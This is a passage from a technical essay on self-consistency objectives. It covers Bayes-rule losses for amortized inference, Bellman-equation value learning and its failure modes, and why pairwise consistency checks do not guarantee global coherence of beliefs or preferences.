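The exact posterior minimizes both terms, so in theory they don't conflict, and the weight λ affects only how stable training is. This holds for real observations from any source, including ones the model describes badly, as long as the network is flexible enough to represent the exact posterior everywhere. A smaller network may have to give up accuracy on one kind of observation to gain it on another.

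Mishra and colleagues tested the combined loss on a version of the measurement example from the previous section, with ten hidden quantities and one measurement of each. The networks trained on 1,024 simulated pairs, and the combined loss also used 32 observations centered on 3 in every dimension, without the true values of the hidden quantities.

The standard estimator already failed for observations centered on 2, two standard deviations from the prior mean, where its variance collapsed to zero. Such observations aren't very unusual, since about 3% of simulated ones are at least as far out. With the added loss, the estimates stayed almost exact up to the farthest test, at 11, well beyond both sets of training data.

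With 100 hidden quantities, the loss still greatly improved accuracy but no longer made it nearly perfect. Four unlabeled observations were enough for a clear improvement, but they helped with distant cases only if they were at least slightly outside the simulated range.

This problem may suit the method unusually well. The exact posterior mean is half the measurement and the variance is constant, so a network that learns the pattern at 3 has a simple rule to extend to 11. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) used similar normal models to estimate p(x), which measures how well a model accounts for the data. With training on unlabeled data at 5, the estimates were nearly perfect at 5 but had a small error at 8. In a second test, which compared two models, training at 3 reduced the bias at 6 without removing it.

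### Where the gains shrink

Mishra and colleagues also analyzed air passenger numbers from 15 European countries to the United States between 2004 and 2019. Their model predicts each year's change from the previous change, household debt and GDP per head. They used 1,024 simulations and applied the self-consistency loss to the real data of 4, 8 or all 15 countries. The table gives the average error over all 15 countries, compared with a long MCMC run. (The measure is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.)

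| Parameter | No added loss | 4 countries | 8 countries | 15 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.086 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| Effect of previous change | 0.161 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| Effect of household debt | 0.154 | 0.112 | 0.068 | 0.014 |
| Effect of GDP per head | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.064 | 0.013 |
| Noise level (logarithm) | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.170 | 0.011 |

The impressive results in the last column come from a network that had trained on every country in the test, so the columns for 4 and 8 countries are more relevant to premise 3, that what holds for the training cases also holds for later ones. With four countries, the error in the noise level hardly changed. With eight, if the estimates for the included countries were as accurate as in the last column, the other seven had an average error of about 0.35 for the noise level, no better than the overall average without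 the added loss. One or two difficult countries could account for this, and the answers for the effect of the previous change agreed closely with MCMC in 14 of the 15 countries.

Kucharský and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used the same data to compare models. Their estimates of p(x) were close to the reference for countries included in the self-consistency training, and improved but were not perfect for the others. They found the same pattern in the reaction times of 17 people, only ten of whom were included in the training.

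The gains seem to come mainly from the real data. When Mishra and colleagues applied the self-consistency loss only to simulated data, as in the earlier method, the network did worse on four of the five parameters than one trained without the loss. A VAE with the correct likelihood did about as well as ordinary simulation training, but it also trained only on simulations, so the comparison doesn't show that the variance is a better objective than the ELBO. A fairer test would be to train both on the same 15 countries.

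Another problem arises when real data come in batches. In *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026) first trained networks on simulations, then applied the self-consistency loss alone to one dataset after another. In a regression problem with ten datasets, the network forgot the earlier ones and ended up less accurate than it had been after the simulations. Keeping a small sample of each earlier dataset and training on it again largely fixed this. Forgetting wasn't noticeable in another study, of reaction times, probably because its datasets were similar. The simulation loss was no longer used at this stage, so the result isn't a direct test of the combined loss, but it does show that making answers coherent in one region can make them less accurate elsewhere.

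*Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) objects that several robust methods, including the one by Mishra and colleagues, need additional data, which limits their use. One reply is to train on each new dataset as it arrives, which gave accurate answers in the experiments on forgetting. But this requires a separate optimization for each dataset, which is direct computation rather than amortized inference.

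### When the likelihood is learned too

Many scientific simulators can produce an observation from z but provide no formula for p(x | z). A second network can learn the likelihood, but the loss then compares one learned function with another. The proof no longer applies, because the two functions can both be wrong and still satisfy the identity.

Mishra and colleagues give the simplest case, in which the learned posterior equals the prior and the learned likelihood is flat. In the disease example, the posterior network outputs 0.01 after every result, and the likelihood network gives a positive result a probability of 0.5 whether or not the patient has the disease. The ratios are 0.01 × 0.5/0.01 and 0.99 × 0.5/0.99, both 0.5, so the loss is zero. These beliefs ignore the test result, but they are also coherent in the full sense. They come from a single distribution in which the disease and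 the test result are independent, so no bookmaker could build a Dutch book against them.

The same is true of any other learned likelihood. If the network has the test backwards, and estimates that 9% of people with the disease and 90% of people without it test positive, a posterior of about 0.001 still satisfies the identity.

The simulation loss excludes these solutions by comparing both networks with simulated pairs where z is known. In an experiment on gene activity, Schmitt and colleagues deliberately used a likelihood network that was too simple and saw no substantial harm to the posterior. But they used simulated observations in the self-consistency loss, so both networks saw data similar to what they were trained on. Little prevents the learned likelihood from being wrong for observations far from the simulated ones.

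The evidence is mixed when the likelihood is learned. Mishra and colleagues still saw clear benefits in the normal example, though with larger errors, and their network restored blurred images of handwritten zeros more faithfully. Kucharský and colleagues found the effect inconsistent. When they trained on the reaction times of all 17 people, estimates of p(x) were almost perfect with the known likelihood, but the added loss brought no apparent improvement with a learned one. They had prevented the self-consistency loss from changing the likelihood network so that the posterior would adapt to the likelihood, but this means the posterior also adapts to the likelihood's mistakes. They suggest retraining the likelihood on new simulations near the current posterior, which would add new information about how z produces x.

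The method's guarantee is therefore strongest when the likelihood has a formula. MCMC usually works in that case too, as Kucharský and colleagues point out, so the trained network's main advantage is speed.

### Coherent answers from a wrong model

Even with a known likelihood, the loss measures only how well the network agrees with the model supplied for training. Suppose the disease actually affects 10% of the people who take the test, but the model still uses 1%. The correct probability after a positive result is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.081), or about 0.53. The network's answer of 0.0917 still has a penalty of zero, while an answer of 0.5, which is almost right, has a penalty of 1.31. More self-consistency training can't fix this, because the loss is calculated from the 1% figure. Counting test results would reveal the error, since about 17% would be positive and the model predicts under 10%.

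In *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025) learn an additional error term from real observations to account for the difference between the simulator and the world, then infer z from the corrected model. They compared their method with several others, including the self-consistency loss, and report that it outperformed previous methods on multiple measures.

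Mishra and colleagues measured how close the network comes to the exact posterior of the stated model. O'Callaghan and colleagues also checked whether the stated uncertainty is right about the true parameters. When the model is wrong, a network can do very well on the first measure and badly on the second, so the later findings don't refute the results of Mishra and colleagues. The correction that O'Callaghan and colleagues propose has a similar weakness, because it helps only if the chosen kind of error term can describe what is wrong with the simulator.

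*Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025) sorts robust methods by the posterior they aim for, and finds that how well the methods it tests work depends largely on the source of the mismatch. Mishra and colleagues compared their loss with three other methods when the prior was wrong, and the other three failed. They say earlier work had already found those methods weak in that situation, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the methods would rank if the likelihood were wrong instead.

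## Bellman equations as a demand for consistent values

The Bellman equation relates the value of a choice now to the values of the choices that follow. Like Bayes' rule, it can serve as a self-consistency target, here for a network's value estimates.

### A two-step problem

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn to collect as much reward as possible over time. A problem consists of states s (the situations the agent can be in), actions a, a numerical reward r for each step, and a probability for each possible next state s′. The rewards and probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes a reward worth γ times as much for each step of delay. The value function Q(s, a) is the expected total of discounted rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and follows some policy afterwards. For the best possible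 policy, it satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. For any other fixed policy, the value of that policy's next action replaces the maximum.

Suppose someone owns a bottle of wine. The owner can sell it today for $50 or pay $2 to store it for a year. Next year the owner can drink it, which is worth $40, or auction it, which brings $80 or $60 with equal probability. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. The auction brings $70 on average, so it beats drinking the wine. Storing the bottle today is therefore worth −2 + 0.9 × 70 = $61, which beats selling it for $50.

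Working backwards like this computes the values directly, and it has to do so for every state. If there are too many states to list, a network can learn Q from experience instead. To choose an action, the agent then only compares the network's values for the available actions, because the looking ahead happened during training.

Suppose the network correctly values the auction at $70 but values storage at $45. The auction value implies that storage is worth $61, so the two sides of the equation differ by 45 − 61 = −16. This difference is the Bellman error. An owner who followed the network would sell today for $50 instead of choosing storage.

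### From the equation to a training target

A table with one entry for each state and action can start from any guesses. A sweep replaces every entry with the right-hand side of the equation, computed from the current guesses. If no guess is wrong by more than e, no average or maximum of the guesses is wrong by more than e, so the new entries are wrong by at most γe. Reducing the largest error at least a hundredfold takes 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. The same argument shows there is only one solution, since a sweep would have to bring two different solutions closer together while leaving both unchanged.

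Temporal-difference (TD) learning makes these corrections from single experiences. The agent takes action a in state s, receives r, reaches s′, and moves Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way toward a target made of r plus the discounted value of the next state. In Q-learning, that value is the one for the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

With α = 0.1, one update raises the network's value for storage from $45 to $46.60. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. The target doesn't depend on what the agent did next, so Q-learning can also learn "off-policy", from data that a different policy produced. With values stored in a table, Q-learning converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

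For a network with parameters θ, Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, give the standard loss:

(Q(s, a; θ) − [r + γ Q(s′, a*; θ̄)])².

Here a* is the best next action and θ̄ is an older copy of the parameters, which training updates slowly. Each training step changes only the estimate on the left and treats the target as fixed. Bellman residual minimization changes both sides to minimize the violation, which is closer to the self-consistency loss of the previous section.

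Direct minimization can distort the learned values when outcomes are random. If a state leads to a value of 80 or 60 with equal probability, the correct value of 70 misses every sample by 10. The loss penalizes these misses, and training can reduce the penalty by making the two later values more alike, even though they really differ. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) explains that an unbiased correction needs two independent samples of the next state from the same starting point, which an agent rarely has.

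### Coherence with a stated reward

When an agent acts on exact values, its choices at different times all serve the same reward. For example, the owner who stores the wine to auction it next year does auction it then. If the reward is money, exact values also rule out the money pump in the first section, because the agent ends up with more money by refusing all the swaps.

The equation doesn't say whether the reward is the right one. If drinking the wine with a friend is really worth $90 to the owner, the values above are still an exact solution to the problem as stated, and the owner who follows them sells the bottle. In fact any table of values is an exact solution for some reward, namely

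r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)].

The Bellman equation constrains an agent only after somebody has fixed the reward. We can interpret a violation of the equation as the change in reward that would make the values exact. For example, a value of $45 for storage would be correct if storage cost $18 instead of $2, so the violation is $16.

### Small violations and large errors

If every value is too high by c, the left side of the equation is too high by c and the right side by γc, so the violation is only c(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 100 in every value produces a violation of 1. These values would be exact if the reward at every step were higher by 1, because an extra reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 100.

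Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, compare this with values that are wrong by 1 in a random direction. The average violation is again 1, so two value functions can look equally good by this measure when one is a hundred times less accurate. They also prove a general bound. If C is the largest violation anywhere, then

C/(1 + γ) ≤ largest error in value ≤ C/(1 − γ).

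At γ = 0.99, if the largest violation of the Bellman equation is 1, the largest error in the values can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

An equal error in every value doesn't change which action looks best. But suppose an agent at a junction has accurate values for the road on the right, and values that are 100 too high all along an endless road on the left. No Bellman equation is off by more than 1, yet the value of turning left is 99 too high, so the agent turns left even if turning right is better by 98.

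Small violations can also add up to a large error without discounting. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that on a fixed path with a known value at the end, the error at any point is exactly the sum of the violations on the rest of the path. A thousand violations of 0.1 add up to 100 if they have the same sign, and typically to about 3 if their signs are random.

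### Data that omit what comes next

If the data are incomplete, a network can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on every step in them and still have the wrong values. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and no rewards, so every correct value is zero. The data contain the step from state 0 to state 1 but nothing about what happens after state 1. A network can then give state 0 any value C and state 1 the value C/γ. The equation holds for every step in the data, but the value of state 0 is wrong by C.

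They tested this on simulated robots by estimating the value of a skilled policy from data collected by noisier versions of it. One method minimized the violation directly, while the other, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly fitted the network to targets from an older copy of itself. The table shows both methods' results for a humanoid robot. The violation is the average squared Bellman error, and the value error is expressed as a fraction of the average true value.

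| Noise in the data | Direct: violation | Direct: value error | Fitted: violation | Fitted: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

With noisy data, direct minimization had far smaller violations than fitted Q-evaluation but far larger errors. Randomness in the outcomes can't explain this, since the simulations were deterministic. Direct minimization can change the values of next steps that can't be checked against the data, just as a learned likelihood in the previous section could change to agree with a wrong posterior. Fitted Q-evaluation can't adjust its targets in this way, but it depends on the network generalizing well to the missing steps during training.

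The Bellman error is more useful when the data come from the policy being evaluated. Fujimoto and colleagues found that, with such data, it was strongly correlated with the value error for a given method but still didn't rank different methods correctly.

### When the values diverge

Bootstrapping can make value estimates worse. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) uses an example in which state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, all rewards are zero and γ = 0.99. In a standard version, the value function gives state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w, where w is its only weight and should be zero.

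An update in state 1 moves the value w toward a target of 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, which is further from zero, so it multiplies w by 1 + 0.98α. With α = 0.1 and a starting weight of 1, a hundred updates in state 1 alone raise w above 11,000. An update in state 2 moves the value 2w toward the same target and multiplies w by 1 − 0.04α, so it takes about 25 updates in state 2 to undo one in state 1.

Three things together cause this:

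- *Function approximation.* The states share a weight, so raising the value of state 1 also raises the value of state 2. With separate entries in a table, both values would fall to zero.
- *Bootstrapping.* The target is itself an estimate. Training on the observed rewards, which are all zero, would bring w to zero.
- *Off-policy data.* An agent that followed the transitions would spend nearly all its time in state 2, where updates shrink w. Data that contain both states equally often make it grow.

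Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call this combination the "deadly triad". The best-known example is a star-shaped problem that Leemon Baird published in 1995. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts it with TD-Gammon, an early backgammon program that also used bootstrapping and a network. TD-Gammon learned from its own games, so its data came from the policy it was evaluating. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the instability to bootstrapping methods, which typically don't minimize any fixed objective.

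The combination doesn't always fail. The deep Q-network (DQN), which combines Q-learning with a deep network, has all three ingredients and still learned to play many Atari video games, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) points out. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023), neural networks converged even on Baird's problem. Baird proposed minimizing the violation directly, which does converge, but it is the method that did so badly on incomplete data. There seems to be a trade-off between a stable method that can settle on wrong values and a usually more accurate one that can diverge.

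### Delusional bias

Q-learning can also converge and still choose badly. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) identified one cause, delusional bias, in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*. Each update uses the value of the best next action, but when one network covers all the states, there may be no parameter setting that makes it choose all of those actions. The updates then propagate values that no policy the network can represent would achieve.

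Their example has four states in a row and no discounting. In each state the agent can continue or stop. Continuing leads to the next state, and continuing from state 4 earns 2 and ends the episode. Stopping ends the episode with nothing, except in state 1, where it earns 0.3 and has a 10% chance of moving the agent to state 4. The value function has two weights, u and v:

| State | Value of stopping | Value of continuing |
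|---|---|---|
| 1 | v | 0.8u |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8u |
| 3 | 0 | −u |
| 4 | v | −u |

Continuing everywhere would earn 2, but no weights produce that policy, because the agent continues in state 2 only if u is positive and in state 3 only if u is negative. The best policy the weights can produce stops in state 1 and continues in state 4, and earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. The weights u = −2 and v = 0.5 produce it and give the correct values for both of those choices.

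Q-learning doesn't stay there:

1. At u = −2, continuing in state 3 has a value of 2, the best available there.
2. An update for continuing in state 2 therefore has a target of 2. Its current value is 0.8 × −2 = −1.6, so the update raises u.
3. Raising u lowers −u, the value of continuing in states 3 and 4. This removes the reason for the high target in state 2.
4. Updates in states 3 and 4 push u back down, and the weights settle at a compromise, with u ≈ −0.235 and v ≈ 0.279.
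5. In state 4, stopping now has a value of 0.279 and continuing only 0.235. The agent stops in both state 1 and state 4, and earns 0.3.

The loss of 0.2 arises because the update for state 2 relies on continuing in state 3, and no policy with these weights can continue in both states. The weights for the better policy were available, and each update on its own is correct by the Bellman equation.

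Lu and colleagues address this by keeping several values for each action, recording the choices each value relies on, and discarding any value whose choices can't occur together. They prove that this method finds the best expressible policy when the values are stored in a table. In small grid worlds with random features, the usual methods produced policies with a value of zero in 19 of 20 trials, while theirs came close to the best possible value.

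The method needs a test of whether some setting of the parameters produces a given list of choices. For functions that are linear in their weights, this means solving a set of linear inequalities, which is tractable. For deep networks the test is NP-hard, like the problems in the first section. A larger network can express more combinations of choices, but there are always some that a network of fixed size can't express. The theory doesn't establish how often those combinations come up in practice.

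### The ConQUR penalty

Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020), in *ConQUR*, replaced the exact test with a penalty. Training keeps a list of the next actions that its targets relied on. For each state s′ and action a on the list, it adds

the sum over all actions a′ of max(0, Q(s′, a′) − Q(s′, a))

to the usual loss, multiplied by a weight λ. The penalty is zero if the network still prefers the listed action. In the four-state example, suppose the target for state 2 relied on continuing in state 3, and u has since risen to 0.5. Stopping in state 3 now has a value of 0 and continuing has −0.5, so the penalty is 0.5.

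This avoids the heavy computation of an exact method, which would have to check that all the listed choices are possible together and then fit the network subject to all of them. Even in the linear case, the number of constraints grows with the data.

Su and colleagues first added the penalty alone to DQN and its variant double DQN, and tested both on 19 Atari games. With λ fixed at 0.5, each penalized version beat its baseline in 11 games, which is hardly better than chance. With the best λ for each game, they did so in 16 and 17 games, but choosing λ by the final score favors the method.

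The full system, ConQUR, also searches over several networks that rely on different choices. Su and colleagues tested it on 59 games, retraining only the last layer of already trained DQNs. Scores rose by 189% on average, though a few games account for much of this (the score in one was 35 times higher). In a stricter comparison, with 16 ordinary networks that had the same extra training but no penalty, ConQUR was at least 10% better in 16 games, 1–10% better in 19, within 1% in 16 and more than 1% worse in 8.

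Su and colleagues take the gains as strong evidence that delusional bias occurs in practice. That is plausible, because the earlier layers were frozen and the improvement can't have come from better features. But retraining only one layer also limits the policies the network can express, and delusional bias should be worst when those policies are most limited. The results are weaker evidence about networks that train all their layers.

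### Value learning at scale

More data and larger networks don't necessarily fix the accumulation of small violations. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained standard methods on up to a billion steps of simulated robot data. Every method failed completely on the hardest of the four tasks. Using networks up to 35 times larger improved performance on some tasks, but the methods still didn't master them. The data covered the tasks well, and Park and colleagues had removed goals that might require generalizing to unfamiliar cases. At least for these methods, the failures are therefore evidence against premise 2, that training can find a suitable function for the cases it covers.

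One experiment, meant to isolate the cause, used a "combination lock", a row of states in which one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Ordinary Q-learning had about the same TD error as a version with 64-step targets, but much larger value errors, which grew with distance from the goal. Changing the network size or learning rate made little difference.

In a later test of the same kind, Xu and colleagues lengthened the lock from 512 to 4,096 states, and the error of one-step learning grew about a thousandfold. Eight times as many violations of the same size would increase the error at most eightfold, unless they had mostly canceled out in the shorter lock. So the violations probably also got larger, which the accumulation of small errors doesn't explain.

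Other work is more encouraging about scale. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) used small runs to predict how much data and computation larger runs need to reach a given performance. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) made accurate predictions for up to a hundred times more computation in two game environments. These forecasts are consistent with Park and colleagues' results, because a method can improve predictably and still level off well below a perfect score.

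Looking several steps ahead reduces the number of estimates chained together, but the target then includes actions from the recorded data, which may be bad, so a good first move followed by a recorded blunder gets too low a value. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon can also discard information that no later algorithm can recover.

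Abraham and colleagues use the recorded steps only to set limits on values. Suppose that, without discounting, a recorded sequence earned 5 and reached a state worth 10. The value of its first action must then be at least 15, because the best policy does at least as well as copying the sequence. Their method adds a penalty to the ordinary one-step loss when a value breaks this lower limit or a matching upper one. When outcomes are random, the limits hold only on average, so a lucky sequence can push a value too high.

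Xu and colleagues instead extend the target through a recorded action only if the network assigns that action a value at least as high as that of the best of several alternatives. On six groups of simulated robot tasks, this method reached an average success rate of 74%, against 62% for Abraham and colleagues' method and 49% for the best ordinary TD method. Most of its targets (77%) covered only one step. The method relies on the network's ranking of the actions, so a wrong ranking can admit a bad action or exclude a good one.

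The problem with random outcomes doesn't arise in language models, because the next state is the text so far plus the chosen token (a word or part of a word). *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the scores a model gives to possible next tokens as values. It adds up the violations over a whole response and squares the total. A thousand violations of 0.1 with the same sign contribute 10,000 to this loss, but only 10 to a loss that squares each one separately. Violations with opposite signs cancel, so a low loss on one response doesn't show that the value of every token is right.

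On six sets of mathematics problems, the method scored 1.3 percentage points higher on average than GRPO, a common way of training models to reason. It also outperformed PPO, an older method, with 22.5% less training time. These scores measure how many problems the model solved, so they are only indirect evidence that its values became more consistent.

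## Why agreement between pairs does not guarantee overall coherence

Suppose an agent believes that A = B, that B = C, and that A ≠ C. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, so checking them in pairs reveals no conflict. But all three can't be true, because the first two imply that A = C. The beliefs are locally consistent, meaning that they agree within each small group someone checks, but they aren't globally coherent, because no state of the world fits all of them.

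The Bellman equation was a favorable case, because only one set of values satisfies it exactly at every state. Checking a few beliefs or preferences at a time often gives no such guarantee. This is a problem for premise 2 (that training can find a suitable function), because a training objective usually compares only a few answers at a time.

### Three reasonable pairs and a sure loss

The same thing can happen with probabilities, where it is harder to see. Suppose an agent gives each of three events A, B and C a probability of 0.5. It also believes, for each pair, that the two events will differ (exactly one of them will happen) with probability 0.9. Each pair has a perfectly good joint distribution:

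| | B happens | B doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| A happens | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| A doesn't happen | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The tables for the other two pairs look the same, and all three tables agree that each event has a probability of 0.5. But each event either happens or doesn't, so at least two of the three must match, and at most two pairs can differ. If we sell the agent a 90-cent ticket for each pair that pays $1 if the two events differ, the agent pays $2.70 and gets back at most $2.

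Abramsky (2014) proves the general rule in *Contextual Semantics*. If N statements can't all be true, at least one is always false, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1. Their probabilities of being true therefore add up to at most N − 1. Here that limit is 2, and the agent's probabilities exceed it by adding up to 2.7. If all three pairs have the same probability of differing, that probability can be at most 2/3.

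Abramsky uses the rule to explain Bell's theorem in quantum physics. On each run, two experimenters each make one of two possible measurements. Quantum theory allows four statements about their results, which can't all be true, to have probabilities of 1, 3/4, 3/4 and 3/4. These add up to 3.25, which exceeds the limit of 3. No bookmaker can profit from this, because each run reveals only one of the four pairs of results, so only one ticket can be settled. An agent with the 0.9 beliefs would be equally safe, though still incoherent, if only one of its three pairs were ever revealed.

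### Chains and rings

An agent may have a probability distribution over each of several groups of variables, with any two of these distributions agreeing about the variables they share. In 1962, the mathematician Nikolai Vorob'ev showed that this pairwise agreement guarantees a joint distribution consistent with all of them exactly when the groups form an acyclic pattern. *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) sets out his theorem.

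To test whether a pattern is acyclic, we repeatedly cross out any variable that appears in only one group and any group that lies inside another. The pattern is acyclic if this removes everything.

- *A chain, {A, B} and {B, C}.* A and C each appear in only one group. Crossing them out leaves B in both groups, so one group lies inside the other, and the rest disappears.
- *A ring, {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}.* Every variable appears in two groups and no group lies inside another, so the test can't even start.

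For the chain we can write down a joint distribution directly:

p(a, b, c) = p(a, b) p(b, c) / p(b).

Atserias and Kolaitis show that this is the joint distribution with the highest entropy, which roughly means that it adds as few assumptions as possible to the two distributions it combines. With the numbers above, A and C match if neither neighboring pair differs or if both do, with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so they differ with probability 0.18. In other joint distributions for the same chain, this probability can be anything from 0 to 0.2, so a belief of 0.9 is far outside the range. A pairwise check misses this because the table for A and C shares only one event with each of the other two.

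An agent can still be coherent on a ring. If the agent had said 0.6 instead of 0.9, the total would have been 1.8 and a joint distribution would exist. The theorem means only that pairwise agreement on a ring doesn't guarantee a joint distribution. For every cyclic pattern, Atserias and Kolaitis construct an example that agrees pairwise but has no joint distribution. Their result also covers database tables. Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis proved an equivalent theorem for tables in 1983, apparently without knowing of Vorob'ev's.

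*The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality* (Abramsky and Brandenburger, 2011) gives a general treatment of distributions that fit together locally but not globally, and distinguishes degrees of failure. Believing that A = B, B = C and A ≠ C is the most severe kind, because the agent's own beliefs rule out every state of the world. The ticket example is the mildest. The agent considers every combination of two events possible, so a check that ignored the exact probabilities would find no conflict.

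Adding a group can turn a cyclic pattern into an acyclic one. If the agent also has a distribution over A, B and C together, that group contains all three pairs, and the pairs are coherent as long as each one agrees with the group's distribution. But then the agent has to maintain a distribution over all the variables in the ring, which is the computationally demanding task described in the first section.

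Checking a ring directly can also be hard. Suppose a statistics office publishes three tables of counts: age by income, income by region, and age by region. The problem is to decide whether a single list of people could have produced all three. *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020) shows that such problems are NP-complete for any fixed cyclic pattern, including this triangle, but take polynomial time for a fixed acyclic one. The triangle is hard because the counts must be whole numbers. With probabilities, three variables give a linear program of manageable size, and the problem becomes hard again only as the number of variables grows.

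### Rankings need only triples, if they have no gaps

Coherence is easier to check for preferences. If an agent strictly ranks every pair of options and no three options form a cycle, then it has no cycles at all, because any longer cycle would contain a cycle of three. In a longer cycle, the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and so on back to A. The agent must also rank A against C. If it prefers C, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If it prefers A, we can drop B and have a cycle that is one step shorter. Repeating this eventually produces a cycle of three.

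For 1,000 options there are 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. Fortunately, nobody has to go through the triples one by one. It is enough to count each option's wins against the others. In a true ranking the counts are 999, 998 and so on down to 0, and any cycle makes at least two options tie. If w is an option's number of wins, then

number of cyclic triples = number of triples − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all options.

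This count uses each pair only once, but it needs all of them.

Sampling triples at random works much less well. Suppose a policy ranks all 1,000 options correctly except that it prefers the worst to the best. Each of the other 998 options forms a cycle with those two, but only one triple in 166,500 is cyclic. A test of 10,000 random triples would miss the problem about 94% of the time, even though the policy would pay to swap its best option for its worst.

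When some pairs are unranked, checking every triple can't guarantee that an agent's preferences are coherent. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, but has never compared A with C or B with D. Each triple contains only two ranked pairs, so none forms a cycle, but a trader can charge the agent for each swap around the cycle of all four options. Ranking A against C doesn't help, because either ranking creates a cycle of three.

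Training data usually have gaps of this kind. If a policy trains on 50,000 random comparisons among 1,000 options, only about one triple in a thousand has all three of its pairs in the data, so a penalty on cyclic triples in the data would rarely apply. The trained policy may answer every pair, in which case a tester can ask it about the rest. (A later section covers policies that rule out cycles by giving each option a single score.)

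Prices show the same pattern. Suyash Mishra (2026), in *Local verification cannot detect non-transportability*, studies networks of comparisons in which each link gives the difference between two quantities. (This is not the Mishra who worked on self-consistency losses.) One example is a made-up market with 15 currencies, 30 quoted exchange rates and 19 triangles of currencies. The rates around any loop should multiply to 1, since otherwise a trader can profit by trading around it. If all 19 triangles can be checked and all pass, every loop in the market is consistent. If five of the triangles can't be checked because their markets trade at different times, five independent loops can be inconsistent even when every remaining triangle passes.

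The mathematics behind this example is standard and correct, but Mishra's more general claims need narrowing. The central corollary is that no set of local consistency checks can detect an added inconsistency that runs around such a loop. Mishra gives no separate proof, and the definition of a consistency check requires only that it return zero when the nearby comparisons are consistent. If they are already inconsistent, the check can return any value, so its result might well change when the loop inconsistency is added. The corollary holds when the evidence is otherwise locally consistent, which is the case that matters most here.

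Missing comparisons can increase the number of loops that escape the checks, contrary to another corollary, based on simulations, that they can only reduce it. With the four options above, no loop escapes if A and C are compared and both triangles are checked, but the loop of four escapes if that comparison is missing.

### Beliefs need checks of every size

Checking beliefs in groups of any fixed size can't guarantee that they are coherent overall. For n events arranged in a ring, an agent might believe that each event matches the next, except that the last differs from the first. These n beliefs can't all be true. But if any one is left out, the rest form a chain and can all be true, so a check of fewer than n beliefs at a time always passes. With ten events and a probability of 0.95 for each belief, the agent would pay $9.50 for ten tickets that each pay $1 if a different one of the beliefs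 is true, but the tickets can return at most $9 in total.

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves a more general version:

1. Take a connected network and give each link an unknown value of 0 or 1.
2. At each node, require the values of its links to add up to an even or an odd number, with "odd" required at an odd number of nodes.
3. Adding up the totals at all the nodes counts every link twice, so the result must be even. But the requirements make it odd, so they can't all be met.
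4. Leave out any one node, and the remaining requirements can all be met.

Checking k requirements at a time therefore can't reveal the contradiction in a network with more than k nodes. Heng's proof is complete and correct. The idea goes back to Grigori Tseitin's 1968 work, which Atserias and Kolaitis also adapted for their examples.

Heng points out that a contradiction can take little computation to find even when it involves every belief. On a ring, it is enough to assume a value for the first event, follow the beliefs around the ring, and check whether they lead back to the same value. Repair is harder, because finding the smallest set of beliefs to change is NP-hard in a network of beliefs that two things are the same or different. Training has a similar difficulty, because a penalty for a conflict doesn't by itself show which of the conflicting answers is wrong.

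These loops also occur in practice. Heng examined 45 public networks of links between catalogs of concepts, where each link records that two entries mean the same thing. In 23 of them, a chain of links joined two entries that one catalog treats as different, which no pairwise check could detect. Language-model agents that each saw only part of the data left hidden conflicts of this kind in 9 of 40 merges of such catalogs. A check of the whole network removed the conflicts from all nine.

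In the ring, the agent has beliefs only about neighboring events, so some pairs are missing. If it gave a definite answer of "same" or "different" for every pair, coherence within every triple would guarantee overall coherence, for much the same reason as with rankings, but this would not hold if it gave probabilities instead.

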